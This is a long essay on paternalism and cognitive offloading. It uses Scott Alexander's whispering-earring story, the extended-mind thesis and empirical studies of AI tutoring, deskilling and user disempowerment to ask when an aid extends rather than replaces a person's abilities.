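Suppose a woman tells her mother she is thinking of leaving her law firm to make pottery, and her mother immediately lists eleven reasons against it. The daughter may be angry even if all eleven are sound. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argued that offering reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader speaks out of distrust in the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is the other person's to deal with. The mother meets all three conditions if she speaks because she doubts her daughter would think of these reasons herself, her daughter can tell, and she leaves her daughter no chance to work the matter out.

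Galley points out that Tsai distinguishes doubting someone's judgement about what is good for them from doubting their will to act on it. Galley imagines a family who hold an intervention for Tim, an alcoholic. They doubt his will but trust his judgement enough to reason with him. They would show him less respect if they said nothing because they thought he was incapable of seeing that he had a problem. Galley concludes that not trying to persuade someone can also be paternalistic.

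*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts Tsai's claim that persuasion can be objectionable. It reads Tsai as saying that such persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against her will. This explanation fits the lawyer's case well. She might have welcomed all eleven reasons if she had asked her mother's opinion, but even one would have gone against her will if she had said that she didn't want to discuss it.

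In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what she believes or knows. He also argues that Tsai's central example falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. The mother falls short of it too, since she isn't really reasoning with anyone when she lists eleven reasons without pausing for an answer.

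The earring's first whisper isn't much of an insult by any of these standards. Nobody asked for it, and it concerns a decision that belongs to the wearer. But the earring doesn't know her yet and greets everyone with the same words, so she can't reasonably take them as a comment on her. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, makes a similar point about governments. An official who announces that Americans need to save more money is less insulting than an in-law who says it to you. The whisper also gives the wearer information she couldn't easily have found out, as when a stranger mentions that the café's milk is off. Suggesting that she lacks a fact doesn't insult her judgement.

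When the wearer hears the first whisper, she doesn't yet know how reliable the earring is, so the warning is just an opinion to her. An answer she knew to be infallible could intrude on her thinking more than a friend's opinion would, because it would leave her nothing to work out. If the earring also has a low opinion of her judgement, that opinion is accurate. Van Oosterum agrees with the philosopher David Enoch that merely holding a true belief of this kind doesn't wrong anyone, though acting on it might.

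The warning doesn't seem to go against her will either, at least if she knew that the earring talks. But once she has ignored the warning, she may not want to hear it again. This complicates the objection that one warning isn't enough for informed consent. If the earring repeated the warning every morning, it would be nagging her, and if unwelcome persuasion is wrong because it goes against a person's will, the earring might be wronging her too. It could avoid this by asking whether she wanted reminders.

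### Advice that comes as a verdict

After the warning, the earring tells its wearer what would be better for her and doesn't explain why. Many professionals try to avoid this by giving people the facts and leaving the decision to them. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, retells a story by the legal scholar William Simon about how hard that is. Early in his career, Simon defended Mrs Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She could accept a plea deal, which would give her a criminal record that she could apply to have sealed after a year. She hoped Simon would tell her what to do, but he insisted that it was her decision. He listed the pros of the deal, then the cons, and ended by saying that "it wouldn't be total justice." She was ready to refuse. She accepted the deal after a more experienced colleague gave her the same considerations in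 a different order, described the remote possibility of jail in slightly more detail, and left out the remark about justice.

Lichtenberg concludes that people can hardly ever inform someone without also nudging her. In one way, then, the earring is more open than Simon was, because its wearer can tell that it is recommending bread and can resist. But Mrs Jones learned about the possible jail sentence and the sealed record from her lawyers, and she could have used that information to disagree with both of them. The wearer gets only a recommendation, with nothing she could use to argue against it. Shiffrin excuses the woman who persuades her friend because he then decides by his own judgement, so that excuse covers the earring's advice only while the wearer still weighs it.

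The defender can answer that the user asked for the advice. Cholbi thinks people aren't treated paternalistically when they consent to the intervention, and nobody accuses a dietician of paternalism for planning the meals of a client who hired her. Marshall suggests in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that consent may make even underhanded tricks permissible, if someone rationally agrees to let another person persuade her by any means possible and fully understands what may happen.

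A wearer who keeps the earring on because she wants its help has plausibly asked for advice in this way, though without the full understanding Marshall has in mind. She has also asked only once, and the earring then speaks whenever she has a decision to make, whereas someone who calls a friend for advice chooses the question and the moment. One of Alexander's first readers could imagine wanting to *ask* the earring what to do, but didn't want it "telling me everything, all the time."

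The defender could also say that the earring knows its wearer too well to count as an outsider. Tsai argues that a close relationship can make paternalism more acceptable. A wife who thinks her husband will do better at a job interview in a blazer may swap it for the cardigan in his suitcase, but it would be outrageous for a stranger to do this. By the second year, the earring knows its wearer better than any spouse could. But Tsai's explanation also depends on what the relationship requires of both people, including shared projects and mutual trust. The earring shapes the wearer's habits for years, and nothing in the story suggests that she shapes it in return.

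Once the earring articulates its wearer's words for her, it resembles another of Shiffrin's examples, which Galley quotes. A man is asking a question at a talk when an excited colleague interrupts, drowns him out and puts his point better than he could. Shiffrin calls her paternalistic, even though she isn't acting for his sake, because she takes over something that was his to do. The earring now does this with every sentence its wearer speaks. Only the wearer's consent could excuse it, and she probably wasn't agreeing to this when she consented to advice.

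### Locking it away

The vault enforces the earring's own first advice. A woman who hears that advice can still decide to wear the earring, but the vault takes the decision away from her. If she understands exactly what the earring does and wants it anyway, the city is overriding an informed, voluntary choice for her own good. This would be the story's clearest case of hard paternalism. Some readers would have gone further than the sage. One thought the vault wasn't safe enough and wanted to throw the earring into a volcano.

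The city may have had other reasons. Dworkin observes that few laws have a purely paternalistic justification, and mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a helmet law partly because injured riders might need public support. An earring that tells a nurse to neglect her job whenever this would make her happiest endangers her patients, and a city can protect them without being paternalistic. The citizens may also have wanted to protect themselves from temptation. Dworkin compares voters to Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The children of people who voted for the vault could complain that others had imposed it on them, though the voters themselves hardly could.

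A ban is also less personal than most paternalism. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues, against Quong, that a state doesn't deny or diminish a person's moral status when it acts on a justified negative judgement of her abilities. General laws don't single anyone out, so they are less likely to stigmatise people. Tsai likewise thinks people resent paternalistic laws mainly because they lose a choice they care about. The vault is therefore less insulting than a friend who steals the earring from your bedside table, but it leaves you with even less choice, because you might persuade the friend to give the earring back.

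Some philosophers think that even a large benefit can't justify overriding such a choice. Van Oosterum describes Daniel Groll's example of a patient who refuses an operation. His refusal should settle the matter, rather than be one more fact the doctor considers in deciding what is good for him. A woman who wants the earring could likewise say that her choice should settle the matter because it is her brain.

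Van Oosterum thinks this goes too far, and adapts a case from Richard Arneson. Tom has missed out on a job he wanted, or perhaps on a rabbit he hoped to adopt, and has decided to kill himself over it. He is competent, and he knows he will probably change his mind, but his friends can't persuade him to wait. Van Oosterum thinks it would be right to stop him, and concludes that reasons to protect people can outweigh reasons to respect their choices. But the case supports the vault less than it may seem to, because Tom's friends need to hold him back only until he changes his mind, whereas someone who wants the earring may want it just as much in ten years.

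### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good, but he thought the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He argued that others should usually respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free to choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free."

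Lichtenberg notes that in *Principles of Political Economy* Mill also treated contracts in perpetuity as an exception to the rule that governments should leave people alone. He reasoned that people are usually the best judges of their own interests because they judge from experience. This doesn't hold for someone who decides now what will be best for him in the distant future and can't change course if experience proves him wrong. Both of Mill's arguments seem to apply to the earring. A wearer chooses before she knows what the late stage is like, and can no longer reconsider once she reaches it.

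But the earring's wearer has no contract to escape. Mill wanted the law to refuse to enforce slavery contracts. If a man chose to work for a master without pay, Mill's argument wouldn't require anyone to stop him, but no court would send him back if he left. The wearer already has this protection, since nobody will make her put the earring back on. She needs protection from losing the ability to decide to quit, an ability the slave still has. To prevent that loss, the city has to take away the earring, as a government might ban a drug. Mill opposed restrictions on the sale of opium and poisons, though, because they infringed the buyer's liberty, and he recommended warning labels for dangerous substances.

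Dworkin went further than Mill. He thought that because people know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, it would be prudent for them to agree in advance to certain limits on their liberty, much as they take out insurance. They would have most reason to do so for decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible. He mentioned addictive drugs and drugs that destroy a person's mental capacities. He thought paternalism was easiest to justify when it preserves someone's ability to think through her own decisions and carry them out.

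This is a better argument for the vault than concern for people's happiness, because almost everything in the story apart from the first whisper suggests that the wearers do well. A city that judged by wealth and contentment might sooner make its citizens wear the earring than lock it away. A reader commenting on *Contra The Usual Interpretation* wondered whether people will eventually demand that others wear such advisers, to protect themselves from other people's bad decisions. Concern for people's ability to govern themselves is a reason to oppose that too.

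### Irreversible choices that people may make

If a government could limit people's freedom whenever this would leave them with more of it later, it could forbid a great deal. A couple who have a child will be less free for many years. A nun who takes permanent vows gives up marriage, property and most decisions about where she lives. Some boxers damage their brains so badly that they develop dementia, yet many countries allow professional boxing. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die and lose all her later choices, and doctors generally have to accept her refusal if she is competent. Most people would think a government that prevented all of these choices had too little respect for freedom.

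A supporter of the vault could limit the argument to choices that destroy a person's ability to choose. The parents and the nun have fewer options, but they can still think about their lives and regret what they did. This reply doesn't deal with the boxer or the Jehovah's Witness. Perhaps the boxer differs because he only risks dementia, while the story suggests that every long-term wearer loses her neocortex. The Jehovah's Witness differs because doctors could save her only by putting blood into her body against her will, whereas the city only keeps an object out of reach. These differences are real, but they show that the loss of future freedom can't settle the matter by itself. The certainty of the harm, the means of preventing it and the importance of the choice to the person also matter.

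Dworkin took a similar view of dangerous sports. Wearing a seat belt hardly affects the pleasure of driving, but a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a climber's life. He also considered a driver who knows the statistics and still thinks that fastening his seat belt is too much trouble. Dworkin suspected that the driver was giving the inconvenience the wrong weight and would admit it after a serious accident. That test doesn't help with the earring, because a long-term wearer may be unable to look back and admit a mistake.

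Many rational people would probably agree in advance to keeping the earring in the vault, but *Contra The Usual Interpretation* says its author would be "rather tempted" to wear it, and he has thought about it more carefully than most. Dworkin's discussion of suicide suggests a compromise. He saw no reason for rational people to accept an absolute prohibition, but thought they might accept an enforced waiting period, or a board that had to talk with the person and couldn't refuse permission. It is hard to see why they would accept a stricter rule for the earring. He also thought a government should choose the least restrictive way of achieving its aim, even if this is expensive or inconvenient. Announcing what the priests had found would have been less restrictive than the vault, but as far as Alexander tells us, the city never tried it.

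### Holding people back until they know

A soft paternalist can defend the city and still hold that people should be free to make terrible choices. If the wearers' consent was defective because nobody told them about the effect on their brains, they were like the man who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. In that case, the city overrode no voluntary choice by keeping the earring from them, so it wasn't practising hard paternalism.

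This seems right about an uninformed wearer, but it doesn't justify locking the earring away forever. The official may hold the man back only long enough to tell him about the bridge. Likewise, the city could keep the earring from a woman until she had heard about the wasted brains and had time to think about them. If she still wanted it then, a soft paternalist would have to let her have it.

The city could reply that it can't check whether every applicant is choosing voluntarily. Begon notes that soft paternalists sometimes support banning a harmful activity for everyone because people often don't choose it voluntarily. Feinberg defended the ban on slavery contracts partly on the grounds that hardly anyone would sell himself freely and courts would find it very difficult to identify the exceptions. This argument is reasonable when thousands of people want something and officials have only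 a few minutes for each. It is much weaker for a single earring that one person can wear at a time, because the city could spend a year questioning each applicant.

The questioning could itself become paternalistic. Voluntariness comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and Begon warns that officials may set the standard to exclude people whose choices they already distrust. If the sage took wanting the earring as proof that a woman hadn't understood it, no applicant could pass, and he would be practising hard paternalism while claiming only to test understanding. A fair test would have to let the 2026 essayist pass if he accurately described what happens to wearers and explained why he wants the earring anyway.

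Even a justified ban would give the city no right to take the earring from someone who had worn it for twenty years. She would lose what now planned her day, and the city couldn't restore her brain's ability to plan it. This problem didn't arise when the sage asked for the earring, because apparently nobody was wearing it and the High Priest of Joy could hand it over.

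## When does an aid extend abilities, and when does it replace them?

If the city took the earring from a woman who had worn it for twenty years, it might be taking a possession, like her horse, or something closer to a part of her mind. On most theories of autonomy, the strongest objection to the earring is that its wearer loses her ability to plan and judge. But if the earring has become part of her, its defender can reply that she may still have that ability, now located in the earring instead of her brain.

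People routinely rely on objects for things they would otherwise do themselves. A cook who works from a recipe card still controls her own cooking, whereas one who orders every meal from a restaurant may eventually lose the ability to cook. To extend its wearer's abilities rather than replace them, the earring needs to be more like the recipe card than the restaurant.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside her body. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes useful information in a notebook he carries everywhere, and he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers think that because the notebook does for Otto what memory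 does for Inga, he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it, just as she believed it before she searched her memory.

On this view, the information must be easily available when the person needs it, but it doesn't have to be secure or available at all times. A thief could take Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the shower, but Inga's memory has similar limits, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain and she can't recall the address while she is asleep.

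Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They think the first three are crucial but aren't sure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

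A wearer in her third year, who still hears the earring's advice as sentences but no longer evaluates it, seems to meet the first three conditions better than Otto does. The earring speaks whenever she has a decision to make, she doesn't have to look anything up, and she trusts it completely. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about their favourite meals, and perhaps their desires too. An earring that recommends exactly the breakfast its wearer wanted seems very similar to that waiter.

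If these three features are enough, the wearer may still be able to plan despite her withered neocortex, just as Otto can know where the museum is despite his illness. The city would also have another reason to let her keep the earring. Clark and Chalmers expected that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would be a little like injuring his brain, and taking the earring from a long-term wearer might be much worse.

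### Who writes the entries

The comparison is less convincing for the fourth feature. Otto wrote down the address because he had learned it and believed it, but the earring's wearer had no view about bread until the earring recommended it. A waiter who remembers that you love the lamb is keeping track of your preference. If he decides that you would be happier as a vegetarian, that is his own opinion, even if it is a good one. The earring both keeps track of its wearer's preferences and forms opinions of its own. Because its advice is always better than what she would have thought of, much of it must be new to her.

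If the defender drops the fourth condition, which Clark and Chalmers themselves doubted, it becomes too easy to have beliefs. Suppose a man carries an encyclopedia everywhere, consults it constantly, and trusts every word. Without the fourth condition, he may already believe everything in it about Mongolian railways, though he has never opened that volume. Clark and Chalmers ask a similar question, whether someone believes what is on the page in front of him before he reads it, but they don't insist on an answer.

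A better defence would compare the earring to a calculator rather than to a store of beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that Clark and Chalmers have two arguments, one about beliefs and one about processing. A calculator that someone keeps with her and uses consistently might be part of how she thinks, even though she didn't endorse its answers beforehand. The earring also processes information, so perhaps it is part of how its wearer thinks.

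But someone using a calculator has to decide what to calculate. An accountant who divides the year's rent by twelve has decided that she needs the monthly figure, and she will decide what to do with it. The earring chooses both the question and the answer, and in the late stage it also carries out the answer. Clark and Chalmers compare human thinkers to a fish that swims efficiently by using swirls in the water, some of which it makes by flapping its tail. The fish and the water work as a single system, but the fish is still swimming, whereas a late-stage wearer is more like a fish that the current carries along.

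Otto can also revise his notebook. He can cross out the address if the museum moves, and ask his sister about any entry he doesn't understand. The earring's wearer can't see how it weighs her marriage against her work, or change the weighting if she dislikes it. Inga can't look inside her brain either, and most people couldn't say exactly why they like their friends. But Inga can correct her beliefs, as she would if she arrived at 53rd Street and found a car park instead of the museum.

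The earring never misdirects its wearer, so she may have no facts to correct. But people also revise what they want. If Otto decided that he had cared too much about being happy and too little about being useful, he could write this on the first page of his notebook and read it every morning. The earring's wearer has nowhere to record such a change, and the earring would go on aiming at her happiness.

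So the earring could be part of its wearer's extended mind, and she could still fail to govern herself. If Otto's notebook is his memory, whoever writes in it has a great deal of power over him. A prankster who changed "53rd" to "51st" could send him to the wrong street without persuading him of anything. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe the altered entry, but he would go to the wrong street either way.

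### Pills, wheelchairs and muscles

The essayist who defended the earring in 2026 compared it to several ordinary aids. His most persuasive example is the stimulants he takes. They clearly extend an ability, because he uses his attention more when he takes them, and few people would say they do his work for him.

But stimulants don't supply plans. A man who takes one still has to choose between writing his report and alphabetising his records, and the drug will help him concentrate on either. The earring would tell him which to do. The comparison would work if the earring only whispered "Start now" after its wearer had decided what to start.

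He also mentioned wheelchairs when discussing the essay with its readers. A partly paralysed man becomes more mobile in a wheelchair, although his legs may waste away further because he uses them less. This is a good argument against the view that atrophy is in itself a loss of autonomy, because the man can go to more places and decides where he goes.

He never used his legs to decide where to go, though, so he can lose strength in them without losing any of his ability to choose, whereas most people do use the neocortex to choose. A wheelchair that picked its passenger's destinations would be more like the earring, even if he always enjoyed himself when he got there. The man's legs were also already failing when he started using the wheelchair, while the wearer started with a healthy brain. She is more like someone who could walk perfectly well and started using a wheelchair because it was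 faster.

The defender's third comparison, with the unconscious muscle movements of speech, works only up to a point, because people usually learned the automatic movements they care about most through deliberate practice. A pianist doesn't think about her fingers during a fast passage, but she practised it slowly for weeks. If she keeps hitting a wrong note, she can slow down again and try a different fingering. The wearer has practised only responding to clicks, so she can't slow an action down and change how she does it, because she never learned to do it without them.

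### Which losses matter

People have been giving up skills for centuries, mostly without regret. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and they don't consider her disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to perceive the world accurately, sense what matters to her, or act on her values.

The legal philosopher John Danaher took a similarly relaxed view in "Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants" (2018). He examined the complaints that relying on AI assistants makes people's minds degenerate, undermines their autonomy and makes their relationships less valuable. He thought each complaint had merit in some cases, but that none gave people a general reason to avoid assistants. How much it matters if a mental ability degenerates depends on whether the ability is valuable in itself or only for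 what it achieves, and on how badly off the user would be if the assistant stopped working. Giving up a dull mental task can even help someone think, because it frees her attention for other things.

A parent who lets an assistant compare electricity tariffs and uses the time saved to talk with her son has probably gained. It would be different if she asked the assistant what to say to him. Danaher thought people should be more careful about outsourcing an act when its value depends on their personal involvement.

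Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, explains in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015) why such cases might also affect a person's character. Following Aristotle, she thinks people learn to act well by practising, as they learn carpentry. Someone learns how to comfort a grieving friend by trying, noticing that she has said the wrong thing, and doing better next time. If a machine handles the situations in which she would have practised, she may never acquire the skill, or may lose it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She also thinks technology could improve people's moral skills, depending on how they design and use it.

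The earring would give its wearer no such practice, because it finds the right words every time. Her friends would be better comforted than before, but she would gradually lose her own ability to comfort them. Danaher's question about what happens without the assistant also has an alarming answer here, because if she lost the earring on the way to a funeral, she would have no idea what to say.

### Four tests

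These arguments suggest four tests for telling whether a tool extends an ability or replaces it. The tests combine ideas from several authors.

**What can she do without it?** The complexity scientist David Krakauer distinguishes tools that leave people more capable even without the tool from tools that leave them less capable. Practised abacus users can often do sums on an imagined abacus, but people who rely on calculators seldom become quicker at mental arithmetic. This test should be applied with care, because the man in the wheelchair can't get far without his chair either. Failing the test is serious when it involves an ability she needs to run her life.

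One sign that an aid extends a user's abilities is that she sometimes overrules it, since she is then probably still comparing its answers with her own judgment. It can be sensible never to overrule a calculator, so never overruling the tool matters little in arithmetic, but it matters much more when the tool recommends whom she should marry.

An aid that shows its reasons lets the user check its advice, reject it if her values differ, and use it again in a similar case.

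One of the first readers of Scott Alexander's story about the earring thought the crucial question was whether the wearer's ability grows with use. A user's ability should be compared with what it would have been without the aid. A child who uses a calculator all year may end up better at arithmetic than she was in September and still be worse than she would have been without it.

| | Satellite navigation | A good tutor | The earring, early stage | The earring, late stage |
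|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can she do without it? | Usually find her way, less efficiently | More every term | Live as she did before | Very little |
| Does she ever overrule it? | Yes, when she knows a better road | Yes, and the tutor encourages it | Yes, though she regrets it | No |
| Does it show its reasons? | Partly, through the map and traffic warnings | Yes | No | No |
| Does her ability grow with use? | Usually not | Yes | Perhaps, if she works out why the advice was right | No, it wastes away |

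Satellite navigation mostly replaces an ability, but one that many people can do without. There is some evidence of this loss in "Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory during Self-Guided Navigation" (2020). Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline. The follow-up was very small, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use GPS, but they did find that the heavier users' reason for using it wasn't a belief that they had a poor sense of direction.

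The early earring's effect depends a good deal on its wearer. A curious woman could guess each morning what it would recommend, compare its answer with hers, and try to explain the difference, as a chess player does with a book of problems. Even if the earring spoke in the same way to a wearer who simply did as it said, that wearer would learn only to follow advice.

### Learning with help

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning", tested how people learn with AI that can do the work for them. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics problems after a lesson, then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only notes and textbooks, a second could use GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead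 of answers.

| | Practice, compared with notes and textbooks | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it but worse after it was taken away, as one would expect if it was replacing their own work. They didn't seem to realise that they had learned less. The tutoring design largely removed the harm, but its users didn't do detectably better on the exam, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores. Good results with a tool are therefore easy to mistake for growing ability.

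The experiment covered a few sessions at one school, and the pupils took the exam directly after practising, so the results can't show what they remembered a year later. The two chatbots also differed in more than how readily they gave answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and common mistakes, while GPT Base often got the problems wrong.

Professionals can also learn less with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year, and none knew Trio (InfoQ, 2026). Half could ask an AI assistant for help with two programming tasks, and half had only web search and the documentation (Engineer's Codex). Everyone then took a quiz.

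The group with AI averaged 50%, while the group without it averaged about 65% or 67% (Anthropic gives both figures). The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer without AI would outscore one with it about seven times in ten. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The programmers with AI finished only slightly sooner on average, and that difference could easily have been due to chance.

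How programmers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. This fits the idea that a tool extends an ability when its user still does the thinking. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign programmers to use the assistant in these ways, so perhaps the more capable or more interested ones chose to ask about concepts.

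The programmers without AI also ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand how Trio works, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An earring that prevents every mistake would deprive its wearer of such lessons, however carefully she listened. Shen and Tamkin's participants had less than an hour with the new library, though, and a programmer who used it for months might catch up. The AI group learned less of a new skill, but no one in the experiment lost an existing one.

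Some results are more favorable to AI tutoring. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in "AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning", studied 194 students in a physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class where students solved problems together. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and students typically spent less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to guide students through each problem one step at a time without giving away the whole solution. Students were tested soon after the lessons, and on only two topics. Still, the result shows that an AI system can pass the fourth test even when the alternative is good teaching, whereas Bastani's tutor did not pass it when the alternative was notes and textbooks.

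### Losing a skill one already has

The earring's wearer could run her life before she put it on, so the most relevant evidence would come from skilled people who start using a tool and then have to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in "Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy". During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system in the study highlights suspicious spots on the screen.

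Four centres in Poland began using such a system for some of their patients. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done *without* AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and in 22.4% afterwards. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they had become worse at looking for adenomas, it happened within a few months.

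The drop is worrying, but deskilling may not be the cause. The researchers didn't assign centres at random to use AI or go without it. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Including those done with AI, the centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower share than before AI arrived, which suggests that something else had also changed, such as which patients were coming in. A stronger study would assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it.

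Nobody has measured anything like the wasted neocortexes in Alexander's story. Practice can change the brain, but on a much smaller scale. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) scanned trainee taxi drivers in London, who have to memorise thousands of streets. Those who qualified had gained grey matter in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and those who failed hadn't. Budzyń's doctors missed some adenomas and Bastani's pupils got some sums wrong, but none of them lost the ability to plan a day, and each study concerned a single skill. Alexander extends the idea that unused abilities decline to every ability at once, over a lifetime, and no experiment has come close to testing that.

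### What a million and a half conversations can show

People also ask AI systems for help with decisions about their lives, where the abilities at stake are closer to those the earring takes over. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, including some requests of this kind. They define a person as disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, or if her value judgements or actions don't fit her own values. Those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. When they checked a sample of the ratings, over 95% were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

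Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. People seem most willing to hand over their judgement in the areas where Danaher and Vallor thought using it mattered most.

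A few users relied on Claude for nearly everything. Some asked whether to shower or eat first, and the researchers quote the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone." This sounds alarmingly like the earring, but somebody who says this may have been struggling long before she found Claude, and for her Claude may be more like the wheelchair. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. The models had changed, but the people giving ratings and what they were willing to talk about may have changed too.

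None of this shows whether anyone's abilities declined. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so if a woman wrote her own messages in January and couldn't write one by December, they would have seen only unconnected requests. Their definition of disempowerment also concerns how things turn out for a person, not what she is able to do. The earring would rate as severe for disempowerment potential, because its wearer hands over decisions in every area of her life. Yet if her beliefs were true and her actions matched her values, she might not count as disempowered at all. The researchers could reply that she needs certain skills to judge and act by her values, so losing them would be disempowering on their account. They would have to test her without the earring to find out whether she had lost those skills.

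### A model of one person

If the trouble with the earring is that its judgements aren't the wearer's own, a tool that learns to judge as she does might solve it. The writer Gwern Branwen proposed this in *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised 2026). A guardian angel would be a language model trained on one person's emails, notes and conversations until it could imitate her personality, values and preferences. It would do most of her work and screen her messages for scams, while she concentrated on deciding "what is *worth* doing".

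Branwen got part of the idea from his great-aunt, who had received so many fraudulent phone calls that she stopped trusting herself to handle them and let her daughter screen all her calls. This is substitution, since the daughter now does something her mother used to do. But it probably left his great-aunt more in control of her life, because a swindler could no longer talk her out of her savings. Branwen expects AI-generated fraud to soon put everyone in her position.

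Branwen's first principle is that a guardian angel must enhance its user rather than replace her. It must also serve no one else's purposes, and should help her develop her own ideals. When it is unsure what she would want, it asks her, then trains on the answer so that it remembers. Branwen thinks a system that never asks isn't trustworthy. In this respect a guardian angel would be much better than the earring, which never asks its wearer anything. It would also come closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, because many of its judgements would result from hers.

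This is a proposal, and Branwen reports no results. He planned to try a simple version on his own writing in the summer of 2026. He aims to become a hundred times more productive. He now finishes less than one good piece a month and imagines publishing up to three a day, each written almost entirely by the model. At three a day, he would have about 160 minutes of an eight-hour day to read, check and criticise each piece.

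It is hard to say whether that would be enhancement. Branwen would choose the subjects and could reject any draft, so he would pass the test about overruling. But many people find out what they think by writing. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. If a model wrote her next book from a one-sentence summary, it would have to predict ideas she hadn't had yet. She might agree with every page without having done the thinking that would have led her to different conclusions.

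A guardian angel's questions would give its user some practice in judgement, but Branwen hopes that as it learns, it will need to ask only a few hard ones each day. This could create a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automatic control systems in factories took over the routine work and left emergencies to human operators, so the operators had to step in when the work was hardest, after losing the everyday practice that had made them good at it. Someone who answers a few hard questions a day about her own life might be in the same position if she no longer makes any of the easy decisions.

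## What would protect the user better than a warning?

The earring protects its wearer only by telling her at the start to take it off. Many products rely on similar notices, such as medicine leaflets and website terms. The earring's warning doesn't secure informed consent, partly because it explains so little. A fuller warning would protect her only if it changed what she did, and experiments suggest that warnings often change behavior very little.

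### Notices that nobody reads

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service let the company share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The terms would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the clauses about the data and the child.

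The earring gets its warning across much better than NameDrop does. It says its eight words aloud, so everyone who puts it on hears them. Experiments on warnings that people do take in are therefore a better guide to what the earring's warning can achieve.

### Warnings that people notice

If a form arrives with one answer already ticked, many people leave it ticked. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested in *Warning* whether telling people about the ticked answers removes this effect. Participants filled in a practice advance directive about five treatments that can keep a dying person alive, such as a feeding tube. The ticked answers favoured comfort on some forms and a longer life on others. Half the participants learned about the ticks before they began. The rest learned afterwards, then filled in a blank form. The table shows how often people chose comfort.

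| | Comfort already ticked | Longer life already ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warning beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Explanation afterwards, then a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

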